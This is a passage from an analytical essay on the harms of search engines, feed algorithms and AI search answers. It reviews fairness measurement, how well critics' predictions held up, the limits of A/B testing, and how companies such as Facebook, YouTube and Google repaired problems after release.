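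Collecting users' demographic information carries its own risks. Mitra warns that fairness work could lead companies to build large databases of people's race or gender, which governments might use to target marginalised groups. He also says that, in his experience, companies often know the demographics only of signed-in users, who tend to be more satisfied than other users, so an audit of signed-in users may understate the problem.

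LinkedIn has developed a way to measure racial disparities without keeping such a database. Only about 6% of its US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) uses surnames, locations and census tables to estimate the probability that each of the other members belongs to each of six categories. Someone with a 70% probability of belonging to one group and 30% to another counts partly towards the average for each.

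One team at LinkedIn holds these estimates and another holds the ranking results. A protocol lets them match and combine their records in encrypted form, so neither sees the other's data about individuals. They decrypt only the group totals and delete the individual estimates after each measurement. LinkedIn also randomly changes about 5% of the self-reported answers to make it harder to work out what any one person said.

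Osoba and colleagues used the method on two ranking systems in production and found no statistically significant disadvantage for any group. For one of the systems, they combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single group to get more data for each comparison. They also had to leave out members outside the United States and those in some states with stricter privacy laws. The method responds well to the fear of a permanent database, but it still depends on crude categories. Real differences can also go undetected when estimates are uncertain, so the reassuring results need more caution.

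### When equal attention is the wrong aim

Mitra helped define equal expected exposure but now criticises it, using his example of two articles on civil rights, one anti-racist and one white supremacist.

Equal exposure does not suit every ranking. Olteanu and colleagues say that during an election it may be fair to give every party the same opportunity to present its programme, whereas a search for a scientific theory should perhaps put the most up-to-date version first. Biega and colleagues likewise suggest equal attention for a plain list of election candidates. A designer can accept equal exposure for job candidates or holiday flats and reject it for political arguments.

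Many results fall on both sides of that line. News articles compete for readers and income, which is a reason to share attention among publishers, but doing so could promote articles whose claims may be false. A designer who wants to help small publishers would still have to judge merit, by deciding which of them are reliable, before sharing out exposure.

More exposure can harm the person who receives it, although the exposure formula counts every additional viewer as a gain. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a warning by Smith and colleagues that a recommender designed to remove bias may show people's work to users outside their intended audience, some of whom may harass them. A woman who makes videos for other women might prefer 10,000 sympathetic viewers to 50,000 who include hostile strangers.

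### Whether major platforms use this research

Since 2024, Mitra has sharpened his complaint that fair ranking has had little visible effect on popular search engines. In *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, he suggests that the research mostly convinces researchers of their own good intentions and helps technology companies appear ethical. He also wants researchers to test fairness methods on real users, which few have done, partly because they lack access to the companies' data.

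Large companies, including LinkedIn and Pinterest, do sometimes use these methods. Osoba and colleagues also describe a system at Airbnb that measures differences in how often hosts accept bookings, and one at Meta that measures fairness in the delivery of adverts, though measuring unfairness doesn't necessarily reduce it. These four examples concern jobs, homes, product images and adverts. None shows that a general web search engine has adopted fair ranking, which is closer to what Mitra disputes.

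Interviews suggest why published methods may not reach a product even when engineers care about the problem. In 2022, Yan and colleagues spoke to 11 people who built recommender systems at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The interviewees had little time for fairness work, and they struggled to define fairness when sellers and buyers wanted different things or when the system kept learning from its own recommendations.

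LinkedIn changed its rankings substantially in its experiment without a measurable loss of business, which removes one possible excuse for not making rankings fairer. But LinkedIn had an easier task than a web search engine would. Its customers already wanted diverse lists of candidates, and its engineers could base their target on the mix of people who met each recruiter's criteria. Engineers trying to make web search results for "civil rights" fairer have no comparable list from which to calculate the right share for each point of view.

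## How well have the harms of search been predicted?

LinkedIn's engineers set out to correct an imbalance they could already measure. Anticipating a harm is harder because someone has to describe it before there is anything to measure, and Collingridge doubted that people can do this for a new technology. Critics have published warnings about search engines and recommender systems since the 1990s, so we can now check his doubt against their record.

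A vague warning can fit almost any outcome, so it matters how precise a prediction was, as well as who made it and when. A prediction is borne out if later measurements show the harm it described, partly borne out if they show only some of that harm, and not borne out if researchers have run good tests for the harm and not found it. It is untested if nobody has made the measurements needed to check it.

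### Adverts and excluded websites

In 1998, Sergey Brin and Larry Page made one of the most specific early predictions in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the paper that introduced Google. They expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They saw a motive for this bias, because the better a search engine is, the fewer adverts people need to find what they want. They also warned that a search engine could add a little to the scores of friendly companies and subtract a little from those of competitors, which outsiders would struggle to detect. They had a small example of such bias in OpenText, a search engine that reportedly sold top places for particular queries.

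Google began selling adverts two years later. In 2017 the European Commission fined it €2.42 billion for displaying its own shopping-comparison service prominently in search results while demoting rivals, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. This closely resembles the method that Brin and Page described, except that it mainly benefited another Google service. There is no comparable evidence that buying adverts raises a company's position in Google's unpaid results.

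Google's AI Overviews, the AI answers it shows on result pages, give it a newer conflict of interest. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found Google's own adverts on 164 of 7,583 result pages that had an overview. On 39 of those pages an advert appeared above the overview, and no advert appeared inside one. The searches were mostly about sport, entertainment and news, so shoppers probably see adverts much more often. Brin and Page's prediction was partly right, because the conflict of interest is real and Google has favoured itself, but evidence that it favours advertisers in its unpaid ranking is missing.

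In *Shaping the Web* (2000), Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically exclude some sites and types of site in favour of others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They feared that popular and wealthy sites would crowd out the rest. They also doubted that competition would solve the problem, because searchers can't see what an engine has left out. Part of their argument described search engines at the time, which indexed only a fraction of the web. Their forecast was less specific than Brin and Page's because it didn't say how concentrated attention would become.

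Search results did become concentrated. In Xu and colleagues' sample, five websites supplied 47% of the links on first pages of results, and 100 websites supplied 72%. But more than 15,000 websites appeared at least once, and half of all the links led to social media and video platforms, where millions of people post, so a few websites can still present many people's views. Fortunato and colleagues also reported in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (2006) that popular sites received far less traffic than the rich-get-richer theory predicted, because people search for so many different things.

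The evidence therefore partly supports the prediction. These counts show who appears in the results, but to show unfair exclusion, a researcher would also need to know which good pages the engine left out.

### The filter bubble

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser warned that personalisation would surround each person with information that matched what they already thought. In his best-known example, two friends searched for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill, and one got investment news while the other got news of the spill. Pariser clearly described the mechanism, which was the feedback loop between clicks and ranking applied to one person's tastes. But he didn't say how different two people's results would have to be, or how much their opinions would have to change, for the theory to be right.

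Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, note that studies of Google's search engine and of YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles. Social media feeds more closely resemble filter bubbles. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that most of what American adults saw on Facebook in 2020 came from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics.

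Seeing agreeable sources doesn't necessarily change people's minds. During the 2020 US election, Nyhan and colleagues ran an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users and reduced some users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable change in eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more (0.12 standard deviations is small compared with how much people's answers typically vary).

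In a companion experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, the researchers found no significant change in polarisation.

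These experiments tested what happens when a company switches off or weakens its algorithm for people who have used it for years. Gauthier and colleagues tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they assigned 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events, but users who switched away from it did not move back.

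A likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the algorithm was switched off. People who originally chose the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the result means that finding no effect from switching an algorithm off doesn't prove that switching it on was harmless.

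X's algorithm showed Democrats more conservative posts than the chronological feed did (9.3% of the political posts in their feeds, against 5.4%), whereas a filter bubble should show them fewer. Hostility between the parties did not change significantly in either direction. Pariser was partly right about what people see in social media feeds, but the evidence does not support his theory for search, or the common extension that bubbles drive people's opinions apart.

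### Re-ranking hostile posts

The Facebook experiments changed how often people saw sources they agreed with. Later experiments changed how often people saw hostile posts, and did find an effect on polarisation.

For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked posts for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. The extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes down the feed for one group and inserted extra posts of this kind for another.

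After a week, people shown fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People shown more hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. The 95% confidence intervals only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first group). Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change is as large as about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, but the experiment doesn't show that either change would last.

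Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, another also demoted insults and outrage, and a third added items from credible news organisations. On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. People with the alternative feeds spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and reported slightly worse experiences.

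This effect is real but very small, too small for Nyhan and colleagues to have detected. Stray and colleagues think the effect would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because people who write posts would adapt to it, and partly because the extension couldn't change the feeds on people's phones. Nobody has tested this prediction.

The re-ranking experiments show that the order of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents, but not that companies' own algorithms have made people more hostile than a chronological feed would. Gauthier and colleagues made that comparison on X. There is some evidence for the suspected cause. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which personalisation, combined with a ranking that rewarded engagement, increased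 polarisation and the consumption of extreme items. But Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones.

### Do recommendations radicalise viewers?

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known version of this claim in a March 2018 *New York Times* article, *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*. After she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube recommended white supremacist videos to her. When she watched left-wing politicians from another account, it recommended left-wing conspiracy theories. She suggested that YouTube had learned to keep people watching by offering them something more extreme each time. Researchers could test whether recommendations become more extreme and whether viewers do too.

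For the first question, researchers use automated accounts that imitate people with particular tastes. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 of them. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics, but these didn't become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts kept following recommendations. However, the share of recommendations from extremist, conspiratorial and otherwise problematic channels grew, especially for right-leaning accounts.

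A smaller audit, *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, used 360 automated accounts in six political groups. It found that recommendations pulled accounts away from both extremes, and more strongly from the far right. The two audits classified videos differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Neither found the steady escalation that Tufekci described.

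Testing whether recommendations change people's opinions requires human viewers, because automated accounts have no opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* presents four experiments in which just under 9,000 people chose videos on an imitation of YouTube. Recommending more partisan videos had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The experiments were short, and the researchers could not rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

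The evidence therefore does not support the claim that YouTube radicalises viewers in large numbers. A weaker claim, that it helped to radicalise a few people over months or years, is still untested. The claim about YouTube as it was in 2018 is also untested, because the company announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, and audits after that date can't show what the older system did. That change now makes Tufekci's warning look exaggerated, and she may have helped to bring it about.

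### Four warnings about AI answers

In 2022 Shah and Bender warned that AI answers would contain false statements, sound too authoritative, hide the range of available sources, and accept the assumptions in loaded questions. They gave no numbers, but researchers can measure most of these problems.

In the largest audit, between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 queries from its list of trending searches in the United States, using a fresh browser with no search history for each. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of all queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Because the searches were trending, the sample contains many queries about sport and few unusual questions.

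**Unsupported statements.** Xu and colleagues used a language model to divide the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages its overview cited. Human checkers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these claims were missing from the sources, but sources contradicted 2.7% of all claims. One overview said that the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but its sources said that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, and 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim.

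An unsupported claim may still be true. The researchers also couldn't read the social media posts and videos that many overviews cite. If those sources supported every doubtful claim they might have, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Some of the other errors were weather figures that had changed by the time the researchers saved the page.

Even so, Shah and Bender's warning has been borne out, though the problem seems to have shrunk. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several language models with web access, in which the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of statements. The two studies used different questions and standards, so the difference between their results can't be used to measure the rate of progress. Google's overviews also did best on health, where sources supported 94.8% of claims.

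**False authority.** The warning that people will trust AI answers too readily is plausible but has not been tested directly. In a randomised field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Some users may have clicked less because they trusted the answer too readily, and others because it correctly answered a simple question. In another experiment, AI summaries on mock search pages changed people's political attitudes. To test the warning directly, researchers would have to compare how much people trust correct and incorrect answers, and whether they trust the same mistake less in a list of links.

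AI answers often draw on sources that a reader would not find on the first page of ordinary search results. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five AI search systems in September 2025. On average, 53% of the websites that AI Overviews used were not in the top 10 ordinary results, and 27% were not in the top 100. The AI systems often covered about as many topics as the ordinary results.

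Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1, using a published index of news sites that covered about 60% of the overviews' citations. The overviews' sources averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for all the links on the first page. When compared with only the top three links, the overviews' sources scored slightly lower (0.74 against 0.75). The overviews cited social media and video platforms much less often than the first page did.

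Reddit Answers, which summarises discussions on the forum site Reddit, can give narrow answers even when it draws on many communities, because it mostly chooses comments that were already prominent in each discussion. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited it in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*. They took 10,000 questions from 20 communities, about subjects such as money, health and family, and asked it each one three times. A typical answer combined posts from about seven communities. The median comment it used scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of the discussions but only 0.5% of the comments it used.

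Reddit Answers also removed the signs that advice came from personal experience. Words such as "I" and "my" fell from 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments to 0.06% in the answers. Someone who asks how a treatment felt may get a list of recommendations with no sign of any patient's experience. Goyal and colleagues can't tell whether the omitted comments were useful, and low scores are sometimes deserved. The warning was partly correct, because although the systems use many sources, at least one of them leaves out disagreement and the personal experience behind the advice.

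Google had already answered a loaded question uncritically when Shah and Bender wrote about this harm. In 2021, somebody asked it for the ugliest language in India, and it displayed a text box naming Kannada, which tens of millions of people speak. Shah and Bender thought a good system should challenge the assumption behind such a question instead of answering the question.

Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, tested this in January 2026 with searches about two conspiracy theories. One claims that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to change the weather or climate. The other claims that "15-minute cities", a plan to put daily services within a short walk or cycle ride, are a plot to control residents. The researchers used both neutral searches and ones a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation".

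Most AI overviews rejected the conspiracy theories, though often with little more than the word "misinformation". For 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Google did much better on the older theory about aircraft trails, where it had demoted some results after researchers criticised them in 2015. The ordinary search results also included videos and posts that promoted the theories, so the problem isn't unique to AI answers. This warning was partly right, mainly about newer theories that Google has had less time to deal with.

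Shah and Bender were less accurate about what language models would be able to do. They thought such models were not built to reason about arithmetic, time or geography, and that a dialogue system would need science-fiction advances to replace a librarian. Language models now solve hard mathematical problems, and a model can easily ask the follow-up question about insurance that the woman looking for a nurse needed. Several of the practical warnings held up, although part of the technical argument behind them did not.

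### Harms outside the four warnings

None of the four warnings concerned publishers, but publishers' loss of visits is among the best-documented effects of AI answers. In 2015 Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, described this loss, known as the paradox of reuse, as a threat to Wikipedia. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI Overviews reduced visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. They also found that at least half of the pages the overviews cited carried display adverts, so a lost visit often means lost income. One travel blog closed after losing 90% of its traffic.

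Taraborelli's prediction about visits has proved correct. The further prediction that publishers will produce less reporting and AI answers will then get worse is untested. Testing it would take years, and researchers would have to separate the effect of AI answers from the other pressures on newspapers.

Other harms were harder to foresee in detail. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on a man whom the FBI accuses of posing as a professional American football player. He and an accomplice allegedly took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. When some victims grew suspicious and looked him up, search engines and AI systems sometimes confirmed his story because they had drawn on his own social media posts. He also posted a screenshot of an AI Overview that described him as a player.

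By 2024, Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich had listed polluted content and search manipulation among the risks of generative AI, so the general mechanism had been predicted. But a team that tested its system against spam might not have thought of a fraudster using an AI answer as proof of identity. The details of the effect on X were also unexpected. Critics had long expected feed algorithms to influence politics, but the filter bubble theory did not predict a shift in one direction that persisted after users turned the algorithm off.

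Kirsten and colleagues documented another problem that Shah and Bender didn't include. They asked questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither", then repeated them five minutes later. The answer changed in up to 27% of cases, depending on the system. Two people can therefore ask the same question and get opposite answers without having any reason to suspect it.

Someone may have predicted these harms in a paper that few people read.

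### Which predictions succeeded, and why

The same problem affects the whole record. People remember Brin and Page's warning partly because the two went on to build the kind of company they had warned about. If 100 critics each made a prediction with a 10% chance of coming true, about ten would be right, and later writers would quote those ten. Nobody has kept a full list of failed warnings, so the results below don't give a success rate for predictions in general.

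| Prediction | Evidence available at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines funded by adverts will favour advertisers (1998) | A clear incentive, and one engine that reportedly sold top places | Partly borne out |
| Search engines will systematically exclude some sites (2000) | Engines that indexed only part of the web | Partly borne out |
| Personalisation will enclose people in filter bubbles (2011) | A clear incentive and a few personal examples | Partly borne out for what people see in social media feeds; not borne out for search or for polarisation |
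| Reuse of content will cost its producers visits (2015) | A clear incentive, and search engines that already displayed facts from Wikipedia | Borne out for visits; untested for the quality of information |
| Recommendations will radicalise viewers (2018) | A clear incentive and one person's observations | Not borne out for most viewers; untested for small groups |
| AI answers will contain unsupported statements (2022) | Language models that already invented facts | Borne out |
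| AI answers will seem too authoritative (2022) | Research on how people respond to chatbots | Untested |
| AI answers will hide the range of sources (2022) | The design of the proposed systems | Partly borne out |
| AI answers will accept loaded questions (2022) | An embarrassing answer from Google in 2021 | Partly borne out |
| Replacing a librarian will take science-fiction advances (2022) | The abilities of language models at the time | Not borne out |

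One way to reduce this selection is to score a list written beforehand, such as the 16 mechanisms that Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich listed in 2024. The measurements from 2026 already support a few of them, including small errors in restating sources and the loss of visits, but provide little evidence about others, such as concentrated ownership of computing power. The list came from existing research, so some of its entries were already happening and were not really forecasts.

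Successful warnings can also go unrecognized, because a company that acts on a warning may prevent the harm. The complaints of 2015 would look unnecessary to someone who audited searches about aircraft trails in 2026 and didn't know that Google had changed its results.

With these reservations, the better predictions shared two features. They started from something that had already happened on a small scale, such as a bad answer in a text box or a model that invented facts. They also required few further steps to get from there to the predicted harm. For example, publishers lose visits to AI answers regardless of what readers think of what they have read.

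Critics predicted the behaviour of companies and their systems more accurately than the reactions of users. Knowing a company's incentives helped but was not enough. YouTube had a strong incentive to keep people watching, and Tufekci had seen extreme recommendations herself. But for these to cause mass radicalisation, the recommendations had to keep getting more extreme, viewers had to keep accepting them, and the videos had to change viewers' minds. The filter bubble theory was also less reliable at predicting what people would believe than what they would see.

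None of these predictions included an estimate of how large the harm would be. A designer needs at least a rough figure to decide whether a precaution is worth taking, and a publisher planning its budget in 2022 needed to know whether AI answers would reduce its visits from search by 5% or by 40%.

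## Can harms be noticed and repaired after release?

Supporters of correcting harms after release would answer that a company can manage without such estimates if somebody notices the harm, the owner repairs it before it does much damage, and the repair lasts.

### What a company can learn from an A/B test

An A/B test compares averages, and two random groups of users will always differ a little by chance. The analyst therefore chooses two error rates before starting. With a significance level of 5%, a change that makes no difference will still set off a false alarm 5% of the time. With a power of 80%, the test will detect a real change of a given size 80% of the time. For two groups of equal size and these two rates, the standard formula for the number of users in each group is

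n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of users affected under the old version and p₂ is the share under the new one. The denominator is the square of the difference between p₁ and p₂, so the number of users grows very quickly as that difference shrinks.

| What the company hopes to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Share of users who click a result falls from 40% to 39% | 38,000 |
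| A harm rises from 1 to 2 cases per 100,000 users | 2.4 million |
| A harm rises from 1 to 1.5 cases per 100,000 users | 7.8 million |
| A harm rises from 1 to 1.1 cases per 100,000 users | 165 million |

In the second row, the company is trying to distinguish about 24 cases from about 47. In the last row, it would need about 330 million people across the two groups, close to the population of the United States.

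Staged release makes this harder, because the early stages are small. Suppose a service with 100 million users gives a new feature to 1% of them and compares them with a control group of the same size. If the feature doubles a harm that normally affects 1 user in 100,000, the company has slightly less than an even chance of noticing. Comparing the test group with everyone still on the old version helps, but about 1.6 million people would still have to use the new version. Companies also track many measures at once. To keep the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less, a company tracking 100 measures needs a stricter threshold for each, which raises the 2.4 million in the table to about 5.6 million.

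Even a small rise in the rate of a harm can affect thousands of people when a system is widely used. Google's AI Overviews have 2.5 billion monthly users, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of their medical answers. With that many users, the rise in the last row of the table, one more user per million each month, would affect an additional 2,500 people a month.

Even these figures overstate how well the method works, because they depend on the company being able to count the cases. It has no record of people who took the wrong dose, even though it logs every click.

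Slow harms go unnoticed because a two-week test can't show what a feed does to somebody over two years. A company can keep a small group on the old version for much longer, but it has to maintain that version, and it loses track of people who change phones or leave. The result may also come too late to help. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm off did not undo the political shift that followed from switching it on.

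Other harms spread from the test group to the control group. Suppose 5% of users get a new ranking that increases the number of hostile posts they write by 10%. Everyone reads posts by everyone else, so both groups see about 0.5% more hostile posts and the test shows no difference between them. After the full launch, the number of hostile posts rises by 10%. Engineers can reduce the problem by assigning whole regions or circles of friends to one version. But a test on 50 American states has 50 units to compare instead of millions, so it can detect only a large effect.

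Harm to publishers crosses even those boundaries, since a national newspaper has readers in every state. Google brought AI Overviews to the United States in May 2024 and to Italy in March 2025, according to *Affidarsi ai risultati dell'IA per le ricerche su Google* (Toniolo, 2026). To estimate the harm, a researcher could compare newspapers in the two countries during the ten months between launches, though an American election in that period would make the result harder to interpret.

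### Health advice that leaves no record

A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet consulted ChatGPT and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to explain, and they could never recover the conversation. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the case in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* to argue that such harm is hidden from everyone who could correct it.

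Harm from a chatbot's health advice is harder to notice than harm from older kinds of health guidance. A doctor's advice goes into the patient's notes, and a misleading advert stays where a regulator can find it. When a drug harms someone, a report enters a public record, and enough reports can reveal a pattern that no single doctor would have spotted. But only the company that runs a chatbot can see its conversations. A fluent answer also gives the user no reason to complain, so a woman whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a symptom may never connect the answer with her late diagnosis.

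These harms are mostly hidden, but not completely. The bromide case came to light through a report in a medical journal, and journalists can type health questions into a search engine and save the answers. But outsiders can't find out how many people read a bad answer, acted on it and became ill. The company can't easily find out either, because its logs don't show what happens after the conversation.

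DeVerna and colleagues want people to have a right to access their health conversations with AI systems so they can show them to a doctor. They also want a shared system for reporting harm, like the one for drugs, and they want independent researchers to have direct access to deployed systems. These measures would help, but doctors report only a small share of drug side effects, so a similar system for AI could also miss many harms. Linking conversations to illnesses would also expose very private information, and DeVerna and colleagues accept that any such scheme must specify who sees what. The need is growing, since about a third of American adults had used AI for health information or advice by March 2026.

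### Facebook's five points for anger

Facebook changed its feed in January 2018 to favour posts that start exchanges between friends and relatives. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz, using leaked internal documents, reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021 that a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30.

Facebook could test its 2018 ranking change on a sample of users to see whether they commented more, but it couldn't test how publishers and politicians would react, because they write for all their followers at once. Later that year, the head of BuzzFeed complained to the company that divisive posts were doing best. In 2019, Facebook's researchers recorded that one Polish party had moved from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the party blamed the new ranking.

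Facebook's staff noticed the problem early and proposed repairs. In the spring of 2020, the company stopped using predictions that people would keep resharing health and civic posts as a reason to promote them. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, didn't want to extend this change widely if it substantially reduced interactions.

Facebook went further with another repair, which Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus traced in the *Washington Post* in October 2021, using the same leak. From 2017 an "angry" reaction had counted as much as five likes, and staff soon suspected that this would reward bad posts. Analysis in 2019 confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. Facebook cut the weight to four likes in 2018, one and a half in April 2020 and zero that September. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence,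 and were as active as before.

The repair worked and did the company no harm that it could measure, yet it took three years to change one number in a formula. The weight was still zero when Merrill and Oremus wrote. As part of a wider retreat from politics, Facebook began to reduce political posts in the feed in 2021, but its parent company, Meta, announced in January 2025 that it would bring them back.

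A former employee chose which documents to leak, and Facebook replied that partisan division in the United States had been growing for decades before 2018. The documents are good evidence of what the company's staff measured and when they warned their managers, but they can't show how much the feed changed politics in any country.

### YouTube's borderline videos

YouTube announced on 25 January 2019 that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. It left the videos on the site. Journalists, politicians and researchers had been complaining for some time, and Tufekci's article had appeared ten months earlier. In June 2019 the company reported that the time people spent watching such videos through recommendations had fallen by over 50%, and in December it put the fall at 70%.

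Outsiders couldn't check those figures directly, because YouTube doesn't publish viewing time or a list of the videos it demoted. *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) examined YouTube's recommendations instead. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, the researchers collected the videos that YouTube suggested after the latest upload from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels. They trained software to recognise conspiracy videos from their titles, transcripts and comments. About 78% of the videos the software flagged were conspiratorial, and it caught 86% of all the conspiratorial videos.

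Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of these recommendations at the end of 2018 and briefly fell to 3% around the start of June 2019. Faddoul and colleagues consider this mostly consistent with YouTube's claims. But when they gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, which more people see, the share rose steadily after May 2019. By early 2020, this weighted share was only 40% below its level at the time of the announcement.

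The company and the auditors could both be right, because YouTube counted time spent watching, while the auditors counted suggestions made to a visitor with no viewing history. The auditors also found that the three topics YouTube had named in public (the flat earth, miracle cures and the attacks of 11 September 2001) had almost disappeared, while videos about prophecies and secret governments still appeared regularly. YouTube seems to have made the most thorough repairs on the topics that were under the most public scrutiny.

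The same effort produced one of the clearest successes on record. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology followed recommendations of channels from the "Alternative Influence Network", a published list of politically extreme channels. These channels supplied 7.8% of the recommendations in the sample in the first two weeks of February 2019 and 0.4% in the two weeks after 15 February, a fall of about 95%. The channels were easy to identify, and YouTube could act alone. The comparison shows how fast an owner can change a ranking, but it covers too few weeks to show how long the change lasted.

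Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) cite those figures in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* and ask whether the videos simply spread elsewhere. They compared sharing on Twitter and Reddit in the months before and after the announcement, with mainstream news videos as a control. Sharing of the extreme channels' videos and of known conspiracy videos declined on both sites. But Reddit users began to share more videos from channels that specialise in conspiracy theories, including milder videos that YouTube may not have demoted. YouTube made the change for everyone at once, which left no unaffected users for comparison, so something else that changed at the same time may explain these results. Still, since sharing of the targeted videos fell on sites YouTube doesn't own, the change probably did more than move the problem.

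### Rocks, glue and liver tests

Google gave AI Overviews to all its American users in mid-May 2024. Within days, people were posting screenshots of it recommending eating a small rock every day or adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Google explained the answers about two weeks after the launch in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. The rock answer came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished, and almost nobody had asked the question before. Some of the bad advice came from jokes on discussion forums.

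Google had asked people to try to make the feature fail, and had tested it on samples of typical queries and a share of live searches. The company wrote that there is "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". This is the best argument for learning from use, and it is partly right, because testers could not have thought of every odd question. But satire and forum jokes were already common on the web, and a team could have tested for them as a category.

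Google quickly made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries, less use of satire and forum posts, and fewer overviews on health topics. It also claimed to have found a breach of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure isn't an error rate, because the policies cover harmful or obscene content, and an overview can get a date wrong without breaching them.

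At least one of these changes seems to have lasted. In a 2026 audit by Xu and colleagues, overviews cited social media much less often than ordinary results did. The restrictions on health appear to have been looser. eMarketer's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* cites an estimate by the search-marketing company BrightEdge that 89% of healthcare keywords produced an overview in December 2025.

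In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported that some of these health answers were misleading. For a search about the normal range of liver blood tests, Google listed many numbers without accounting for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with liver disease could have concluded that their results were fine and skipped a follow-up appointment. Google removed the overviews for two such queries within about ten days, and Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed the removal. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that Google's clinicians had found much of the information "not inaccurate" and well sourced.

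That defence doesn't address the complaint, which was about missing context. Even if all the numbers were correct, they could have misled a patient to whom they didn't apply.

The repair was also narrow, since Google removed overviews only for specific phrases, not for all health searches (Android Authority, *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice*, 2026). At first, slightly different wording still produced a summary, according to Storyboard18. Those summaries were gone when reporters checked again some hours later, but Google still offered to answer in AI Mode, its chat version of search. Google wrote in 2024 that it doesn't "fix" queries one by one, but from the outside, this case looks much more like one-by-one fixing than a general repair.

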